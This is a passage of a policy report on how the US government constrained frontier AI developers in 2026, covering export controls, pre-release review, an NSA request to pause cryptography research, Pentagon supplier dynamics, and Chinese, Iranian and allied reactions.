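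| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June | None cited by OpenAI | No | OpenAI first released it to a small group |
| White House Accord, 29 September | None, since the commitments are voluntary | No | Six companies signed |
| Request to pause cryptography research, autumn | None known | Apparently not | Three companies reportedly paused |

### Access before release

The June executive order directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before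 the partners' access.

The order disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. It also cites no statute that would allow one, according to the legal-analysis site Just Security, which says courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose one without Congress.

The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court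 to get it. As long as the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials delayed a model because it failed a test or because they disliked its developer.

### The export order against Anthropic

Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both for all customers that night. The ban also covered foreigners living in the United States, because export rules can treat giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Most online services don't know their users' nationality, which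 probably explains why Anthropic cut off everyone.

Unlike the voluntary framework, export controls are backed by a law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the main statute companies use to challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic complied and worked with officials. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a license, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

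It is unclear what changed his mind. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards, while Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says nobody had specified which changes or assurances persuaded officials.

The government's motive is also disputed. By June it had been fighting Anthropic in court for three months, so retaliation was an obvious possible motive. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The reversal after 18 days is some evidence of a real safety concern, since officials who only wanted to hurt Anthropic had little reason to stop so soon. But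 officials could use even a short ban to warn other developers.

Anthropic believes the government should have the power to block unsafe deployments, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, but the article calls this case "arbitrary" and "post-hoc".

### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

On 26 June, two weeks after the export order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had requested the limit. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of government review to become the "long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

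OpenAI had apparently received no order, so it could have refused. Conner argues that the action against Anthropic worked as an implicit threat. The timing makes this plausible, but OpenAI may also have had its own safety concerns or wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer.

Conner calls the system de facto licensing, and some outside the left make the same argument. The Foundation for American Innovation is a think tank that generally favors faster technological progress. Its essay *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted when the president signed the June order that the voluntary program would be involuntary in practice. The label fits GPT-5.6 well, because OpenAI waited for approval and had just seen what could happen to a developer whose release alarmed officials.

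It is less clear whether all the leading models now need approval. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA) scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which he doesn't name. If he is right about the number, there have been more such cases than the two that are public.

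Licensing can be a sensible way to handle a model that is very good at hacking, but this version gives developers no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting through a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. That would give the government a firmer legal power than it has now, but one that is harder to abuse.

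### The White House Accord

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight.

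The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has since given the companies until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

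A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty, but it would still have to deal with the same administration when releasing its next model. The commitments may therefore influence companies more than their legal status suggests. They would matter more if officials began to treat the January standards as a condition for release, but no such plan is public.

Anthropic signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld its exclusion from Pentagon systems. The White House and Anthropic were therefore willing to agree on safety commitments from the company even though the Pentagon called it a supply-chain risk.

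### The request to pause cryptography research

In the autumn, the NSA asked for a pause in research, which was a more unusual request. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

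The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Accounts of what the companies did vary. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had held off since October and that Google's work had nearly stopped in November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). OpenAI's pause became public on 30 November. VandeHei thought it was unclear whether every company had complied.

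In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said that these posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and begun adding safeguards to their models, but they announced no pause. They also defended testing their models' code-breaking abilities before release, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

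If a lab never does the research, no one can steal it from the lab, but defenders learn less about which systems to replace. The NSA isn't a neutral judge of this trade-off because it breaks codes as well as protecting them.

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that the agency is now considering broader rules. Researchers doing sensitive code-breaking work would need security clearances, commercial users would face limits on using AI to find flaws in encryption, and the NSA would see important findings first. Clearances ordinarily control access to government secrets, but these would control work on discoveries that private companies had made with their own money. It is unclear what law would allow that.

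The government also depends on developers for information. In this episode, officials learned of the weaknesses because the companies told them. A right to see findings first would reduce that dependence, but the NSA would still need a company to recognize an important result and report it.

### Customers, courts and publicity

Civilian customers let Anthropic survive without the Pentagon, but they offer much less protection against release controls, which stop a developer from selling them its newest model. The Commerce Department can therefore be more dangerous than the Pentagon to a company that earns almost all its money outside the military. Anthropic could keep selling its older models in June, but a longer ban would have given competitors time to win over customers who wanted the best model.

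A developer can also go to court. Judge Rita Lin suspended most of the penalties against Anthropic about three weeks after the company received formal notice of its designation, soon enough to save much of the business it might have lost. She could do this because the government had issued orders. If the government only makes a request, the developer has to show that the request was really a threat. It also has to sue officials whose goodwill it may need at its next launch. OpenAI would have had a hard time bringing such a case over a 12-day delay.

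Developers can also speak publicly, at relatively little risk. OpenAI described the government's role in its statement about GPT-5.6, after the news had leaked, and still got the government's approval. Lin's ruling gives developers some protection if officials punish them for public criticism. Publicity is less useful when the subject is secret. VandeHei writes that the talks about encryption had been going on since summer, but the public heard about them only in the last days of November and in December.

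Developers can withhold a model too. In April, a month after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the company chose to give its Mythos model only to selected organizations. Senior White House officials were soon discussing collaboration with its chief executive. A model with rare abilities evidently gets a developer access to senior officials. It didn't give Anthropic a veto over government decisions, since Commerce blocked the later Mythos 5 less than two months after that meeting. The right to withhold a model isn't absolute either, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed.

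### Google's drone-swarm exit

A developer may find it easier to turn down one project than to restrict a whole contract. In February 2026, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop coordinated drone swarms while negotiating a separate agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. There is no public sign that the Pentagon punished Google for leaving. They reportedly reached the classified agreement in April, and in May the Pentagon named Google among its suppliers for classified networks.

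Anthropic's refusal that same month differed from Google's because Anthropic wanted to limit what the Pentagon did with a model already in use there, whereas Google declined to help develop something new. When a company leaves a contest, the Pentagon can choose another entrant, and no commander has to give up a tool.

Google's exit limited its own work on the project but may not have limited the use of its models. Under the reported terms of the April agreement, Google has no veto over lawful operations, so it may have no contractual way to stop officers from using its Gemini model to write software for a drone swarm or plan how to use one.

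The exit is also weak evidence that Google acted on principle, because the contest was worth a tiny fraction of one percent of its parent company's annual revenue and a firm can leave a contest for ordinary business reasons. Still, it shows that a developer seeking classified work did not have to accept every weapons-related project.

### Staff protest in 2018 and 2026

In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, and Google let the contract expire. In 2026, about 600 signed a letter protesting the company's classified military work, but Google went ahead with the work.

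Part of the explanation is that the 2026 letter had about a seventh as many signatures, at a much larger company. But even 4,000 signatures might not have been enough, because other conditions had also changed.

In 2018 Google's engineers could slow Maven by refusing to adapt software for it. Most of the people who built Gemini don't connect it to military networks or support it there, so they could withhold their labor from military work only by refusing to work on Gemini at all.

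Secrecy makes organizing harder too. The Maven protesters could describe the drone footage and what the software did with it. Employees without clearances can't find out how the military uses a model on a classified network, so they can only object to what might happen. Google's employees also can no longer ask the company to keep its weapons pledge, which it dropped in 2025.

Google's leaders also had more to lose by giving in than they had over Maven, a modest contract in a market Google was trying to enter. By 2026 its main competitors were making classified agreements, and the Pentagon had just shown how it might treat a company that refused its terms. To succeed, the protesters had to worry management more than these risks did.

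Some employees of OpenAI and Google tried the courts instead, filing a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, although both companies competed with it for Pentagon work. Employees can use such a brief to tell judges what engineers think about the reliability of AI and the effects of punishing a developer for the limits it sets. Filing one takes far fewer people than a strike and doesn't require the employer's agreement. But judges can reject the brief's arguments, and the majority upheld the exclusion.

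Protest could still work if it came from a small group that a company couldn't replace. A few dozen senior researchers threatening to join a competitor might worry a developer more than thousands of signatures. But most of the obvious competitors also sell to the Pentagon, so the threat would be more convincing from people willing to leave the leading companies altogether.

### Bargaining with eight suppliers

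In June the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) described the Pentagon's suppliers for classified networks as "eight of the world's leading AI companies". The Pentagon's choice of models is narrower than that number suggests, because only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, through xAI, are leading developers of proprietary frontier models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter here largely as cloud companies, and Nvidia is best known for its chips.

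Even three suppliers can weaken one another's leverage. A supplier that threatens to leave has leverage roughly equal to what the Pentagon would lose by using the next-best model, plus the cost and delay of switching. Both were high in February, when Claude was the only model on classified systems, but the Pentagon cut Anthropic off anyway. With several suppliers on the same networks, the next refusal should do the Pentagon less harm.

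The most permissive supplier can also weaken the other suppliers' limits. Suppose OpenAI's filters block a request to rank targets and Google's don't. An officer with access to both could move the task to Gemini. OpenAI's limits would then constrain the military only where its model was clearly better.

The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos after the Pentagon excluded the company, presumably because other models could not match its hacking abilities. A developer therefore gets more leverage from being well ahead at something the government needs than from a place on a list of eight. The lead may not last long, since competitors release new models every few months.

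In one respect, having more suppliers does help a developer that refuses. It makes it harder for the Pentagon to argue that one company's restrictions would leave commanders without a working model. It also makes it harder to deny that buying from someone else would be less drastic than excluding the company.

### Do the developers act together?

The developers act together when their interests and the government's coincide. In April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect Chinese competitors that copy their models by training on the models' answers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they had founded with Microsoft. On 2 December eight companies, including those three, backed the government's call to move quickly to encryption that can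 resist quantum computers, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI showed a little more independence in their statement on cryptography, which defended research that the NSA had reportedly asked them to pause. But they also praised the agency's advice, and the White House shared the statement on X, so the disagreement was apparently acceptable to both sides.

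The companies have voiced support for one another over the terms of military use while competing for the work. OpenAI objected to Anthropic's supply-chain designation, but it signed its own classified agreement on the day Hegseth announced the designation. The objection may have been sincere, and the precedent threatened OpenAI too, but the agreement made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Claude.

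Trade associations also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Backing Anthropic this way is relatively safe for a technology company, because the company can oppose a broad reading of the law without confronting a customer itself or committing to refuse anything.

Competitors can't freely agree on a joint refusal, though. If OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed not to sell models for autonomous weapons, the government might call it an illegal boycott under antitrust law. Each could still adopt the same limit independently and publish it, so the others would know they wouldn't be alone in adopting it.

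## How do rival governments interpret the turn?

China's government says Washington uses the American developers for military ends. Iran's Revolutionary Guards go further and treat American technology firms as military targets. But the developers' change of policy probably explains little of what either country has done. China's military was already buying AI before OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024, and Iran had several reasons to attack data centers.

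### China's official statements

On 2 March 2026 a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about reports that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to help it find weaknesses in China's power grids. She replied that Washington "even asks major tech companies to directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). She named no company. She also said the United States had been attacking Chinese networks since before AI, so in her account Washington is drawing the companies into an old practice.

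The official English text uses "asks", but MLex's *China raises 'serious concerns' over reported US AI plans targeting critical infrastructure* (2026), which includes excerpts in Chinese, summarizes her as accusing Washington of "requiring" the companies to help. The difference matters because a company can turn down a request.

On 11 March Jiang Bin, a Chinese Defense Ministry spokesman, commented on the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI and on the American operations in Venezuela and Iran. He warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to a loss of control like the one in the film *The Terminator*. He also opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". Dario Amodei had recommended a strategy close to this for democracies in 2024.

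China's Ministry of National Defense's *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* makes a firmer commitment in its English version than in its Chinese one. In the English version, Jiang says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese text says only that people should take the lead in military uses of AI, which is weaker because a commander can lead a campaign without controlling each weapon. A translator may simply have added the clause, but Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026), an English report by China's state news agency, repeated the stronger version.

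### Instruments, hypocrites or examples

Chinese officials and scholars interpret the turn in roughly three ways. They see the developers as instruments of the American state, as proof of an American double standard, or as an example for China to match.

The view that the developers are **instruments of the state** is common outside China too. Chen Liang, a strategy scholar at Singapore Management University, argues that advanced AI is inseparable from state power in both countries, and he expects both to require domestic language models in critical infrastructure. An October 2025 article in the state newspaper China Daily calls Silicon Valley's military work a return to its roots, since DARPA shaped the internet and GPS. In this view, Google's withdrawal from Project Maven was a brief exception.

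Events in 2026 partly support this view. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and OpenAI held back a model at the government's request. But Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's terms, which is hard to explain if the developers are merely instruments.

American officials have argued for years that no one should trust Chinese technology companies because Chinese law can force them to help the army and the intelligence services. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) describes Chinese writers accusing the US of a **double standard** and asking why anyone should trust American AI if Washington can compel access to it. One of them, the researcher Gao Lingyun, wrote that "national security" had become a political tool for making companies serve the government's interests.

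This criticism is fair about what the American government has demanded, but weaker about what a company can do in response. Anthropic refused in public, sued, and won in one of two courts. According to *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, a collection of translated reactions from the newsletter ChinaTalk, all companies in China have to hand over user data if the government asks. The collection also quotes a commenter on a Taiwanese forum who asked whether DeepSeek's founder would dare tell the Chinese military what it could use his model for.

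The evidence that China sees **an example to match** is more indirect. Liu and Li (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化*, examined the Pentagon's AI strategy, including its efforts to merge military and civilian technology. They predicted that the strategy would push other countries to make similar changes, and urged China to prepare. But they covered American strategy as a whole, and published when the developers had barely begun to change their rules.

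Some Chinese companies clearly have American examples in mind. Jingan Technology, a Hangzhou firm, markets its surveillance-analysis system as a counterpart to products from Palantir and Anduril, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *The Rise of Chinese Defense AI*. But China already had a policy, military-civil fusion, of drawing civilian companies into military work. CGAIG's *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis by Zhang Aoran from an AI governance center at Fudan University in Shanghai, contrasts the United States, which quickly connects commercial models to military needs, with China, which relies more on state planning and centralized procurement. American speed may impress Chinese planners, but they didn't get the idea of using private firms from OpenAI or Google.

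### How Chinese observers read the Anthropic dispute

Many Chinese commentators enjoyed Anthropic's trouble with the Pentagon. The company had barred Chinese-controlled firms from its models in September 2025 and campaigned for tighter limits on chip sales to China. In the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, it accused three Chinese developers of copying its models. A common response was "the thief crying thief", because Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data without asking permission.

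Most of the commentary took the dispute as a sign of state control. TMTPost, a Chinese technology publication, wrote that idealists like Anthropic would end up "under the wheels of power". Others argued that a company may decide whether to do military work but can't tell an army how to use the products it buys. According to ChinaTalk, many observers thought China had settled this question years ago by never letting commercial developers believe they could set such limits.

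The same events can also show the limits of state control, since a government in full control of its technology companies would not have to fight them in public. TMTPost described an open fight between Washington and Silicon Valley, and the news outlet The Paper noted that more than 550 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Zhang's June analysis likewise treats Congress, the courts and purchasing rules as real but limited checks on the American military.

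He is more pessimistic about the companies. He argues that the Pentagon has weakened each supplier's power to enforce its own rules by putting several of them on its classified networks. He cites a Reuters report that Google's classified agreement includes language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Later events fit his argument. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

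Some Chinese writers took Anthropic's principles seriously. Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the news site Guancha, argued that the company fears powerful AI in anyone's hands and therefore "draws red lines in both directions". Yang (2026), in *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, interviewed two scholars who largely shared Anthropic's concerns. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan said that today's language models are not predictable or robust enough for lethal autonomous weapons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thought that punishing a company for its safety rules would lead other companies to put contracts first.

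The Atlantic Council and ChinaTalk surveyed reactions from the first weeks of the dispute, so they can't show whether Judge Lin's final ruling for Anthropic in August changed anyone's mind in China.

### What China's military did

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a military tool they had built on Meta's Llama 2. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. The researchers intended ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024). Meta called the use unauthorized (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) but had no practical way to stop it.

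Reuters published the story on 1 November 2024, three days before Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies. RSIS (2025), from a school of international studies in Singapore, treats both as examples of the same problem, that a developer can't control what armies do with a model it has released. The Chinese researchers' paper came out five months before Meta's exception, so it can't have been a response to it. Embarrassment over the story may have encouraged Meta to announce the exception when it did, but Meta couldn't have arranged a program with 14 partners in three days.

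China's wider effort is older still. Xi Jinping called for "intelligentized" armed forces in 2017, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A separate CSET study examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and found that at least 1,560 organizations had won one. The requests in CSET's *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"* cover AI for every domain of warfare and start in January 2023, a year before OpenAI deleted its ban on military use.

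The Chinese military's use of DeepSeek came after the American turn had begun. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, judges that the Chinese military very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that in August 2025 one unit requested a DeepSeek-based system for translation, document drafting and the analysis of flight paths and images. Another request was for a system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. DeepSeek had just released a strong Chinese model that anyone could download, which explains the timing more simply than American policy does.

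China's military also seems to be moving away from American hardware. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, studied several hundred of the military's tenders. He told Reuters that in 2025 the military made more use of contractors claiming to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips (Taipei Times (2025)). Distrust of American suppliers may be part of the reason, but so are American export controls, which make the best foreign chips hard to get. For AI models, American developers imposed some of the limits themselves, as Anthropic did in 2025.

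The turn may have affected Chinese views of hosted American models more than it affected military buying. When Anthropic accused the three developers of copying, it said it could trace some of the requests to individual researchers. A Guancha column called this the best advertisement yet for open models, which customers can run on their own machines. OpenAI presents monitoring as a safeguard on military use, but a foreign customer can see it as surveillance by an American company.

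### Iran's attacks on data centers

On 1 March, the day after the war began, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Amazon said drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune (2026)). Kahn (2026) reported that the attacks disrupted banking and payments. *Clouds of war* (2026), an article from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls this the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centers in a military operation.

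Iranian state television claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had wanted to identify the centers' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. About ten days later, the Tasnim news agency, which has ties to the Guards, listed roughly 30 sites of companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Palantir. It called them "enemy technology infrastructure", according to Euronews' *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* (2026). SMEX, a regional digital-rights group, writes that Tasnim justified the threat by saying the companies supply technology to the Israeli military.

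On 31 March the Guards themselves named 18 firms and accused American technology and AI companies of being "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", bne IntelliNews reported. The list included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and Palantir, along with Boeing and the bank JP Morgan. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it, although the press had widely reported the American military's use of Claude. The Guards appear to have chosen large, familiar companies and were probably not following which developers had changed their usage policies.

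Two days later the Guards claimed to have destroyed an Amazon center in Bahrain in retaliation for assassinations (Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026)). Bahrain confirmed only a fire at an unnamed company's facility (Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*). On 21 July the Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's infrastructure there again, this time with cruise missiles, though nobody could verify this on the day (Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026)). They gave American strikes on a nuclear plant under construction as the reason (w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*). ICT Business describes satellite images showing damage at two sites in Bahrain, which give the Guards' claims some support.

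Iran's explanations therefore changed from one attack to the next, and the July one had nothing to do with AI. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from a British defense think tank, suggests that Iran wanted to deter its enemies, impose economic costs and affect cloud services that militaries use. Murphy, in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, thinks the Emirati sites may have been targets of opportunity, because data centers are large, fragile and have no air defenses of their own. ACLED (2026), which collects data on conflicts, found that Iran and the groups it backs hit energy facilities most often, followed by airports and ports. Data centers were a small part of a much wider campaign against the Gulf economies.

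### When can a data center be a lawful target?

Under the law of war, an attacker may strike an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test in detail. The test depends on how the military uses the particular building, or will use it, so a contract between its owner and an army is not enough.

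| Situation | Is the data center a lawful target? |
|---|---|
| Its owner has a military contract, but the site does no military work | No |
| It once trained a model that an army now runs elsewhere | No |
| It stores personnel records of civilian officials with no military role | No |
| It stores intelligence or runs AI for operations in the war | Usually yes |
| It does both military and civilian work | Usually yes, but the attacker must still weigh the civilian harm |
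| The attacker is unsure what it does | No, since the attacker must presume that it is civilian |

Governments and lawyers disagree about buildings that house both military and civilian servers. In the American and Israeli view, the whole building becomes a military target, so an attacker doesn't have to count the loss of the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count it. The Red Cross's stricter view would have protected Amazon's civilian customers better, but the United States has long favored the looser one. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue that American practice since the 1991 Gulf War has helped expand attacks on objects with both military and civilian uses.

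Iran's first stated reason fails the test in any case, because an attacker has to establish what a building does before striking it. There is no public evidence that any army was using the three centers. The Pentagon generally requires its cloud suppliers to keep data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, so the centers are unlikely to have held its most sensitive data. Military use for AI is more plausible than for storage, because a nearby data center can return answers faster. If American forces were using the centers to run AI for the war, the centers could have been lawful targets, but Iran would still have had to weigh the harm to civilians.

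Legal scholars told The Intercept (2026) that cloud infrastructure can become a target when a military runs on it. A developer can reduce the danger to its other customers by keeping military work in separate buildings, as the Pentagon already does with some classified systems. The danger also extends to employees. UNIDIR notes that civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in fighting, and it is unsettled whether running a shared data center counts. The same uncertainty could apply to a company engineer working beside an American command in wartime.

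### Russia

Russia's view of the developers is harder to establish than its conduct in the war. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, assessed in July that Russia and China were likely helping Iran target American bases. Iran had also used a reconnaissance satellite it bought from China in 2024. This makes China's complaints about American military technology look selective, but it is weak evidence of what Moscow thinks of OpenAI or Google.

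### Allies and partners

Allied governments can use some of the technology, since Meta's military exception for Llama also covers NATO and several allies. But they have reason to worry about depending on American firms. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Indian developers lost access to them overnight. Constantin reports that in Europe, the French company Mistral has been building defense models. She adds that the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European developer refusing such a use would have to rely on its contract.

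In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Oxford researcher Rosen expects the dispute to have consequences well beyond Washington. Taiwanese opinion was split. Pei-Shiue Hsieh, a Taiwanese defense analyst, feared that a successful refusal by Anthropic would spread to other companies and leave China with an overwhelming advantage in military AI. Another Taiwanese writer worried that companies would no longer dare to refuse the military at all. Most of this evidence comes from companies and commentators, so it only weakly supports the idea that allied governments now see the developers as extensions of Washington.

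### The US–China talks on human control

After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

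Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Even Bessent's wording is open to interpretation, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without approving each target.

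China's phrase closely resembles Jiang's English statement in March, which suggests a settled diplomatic position. The similarity doesn't show how much control Chinese commanders want to keep. In February 2025 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article by the scholar Zhu Qichao describing a shift from people operating weapons to people supervising them from outside. He treated responsibility for the weapons' mistakes as an open question.

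Mao and Jiang were answering questions that invited them to criticize Washington, and Chinese outlets have reason to make American policy look chaotic. Iran's Guards had to justify attacks on civilian businesses. They may all believe what they said, but they would probably have said much the same if they didn't. A binding rule requiring human approval of strikes by China's own forces would be better evidence of Beijing's beliefs, as would a Chinese developer that refused a military use and stayed in business.
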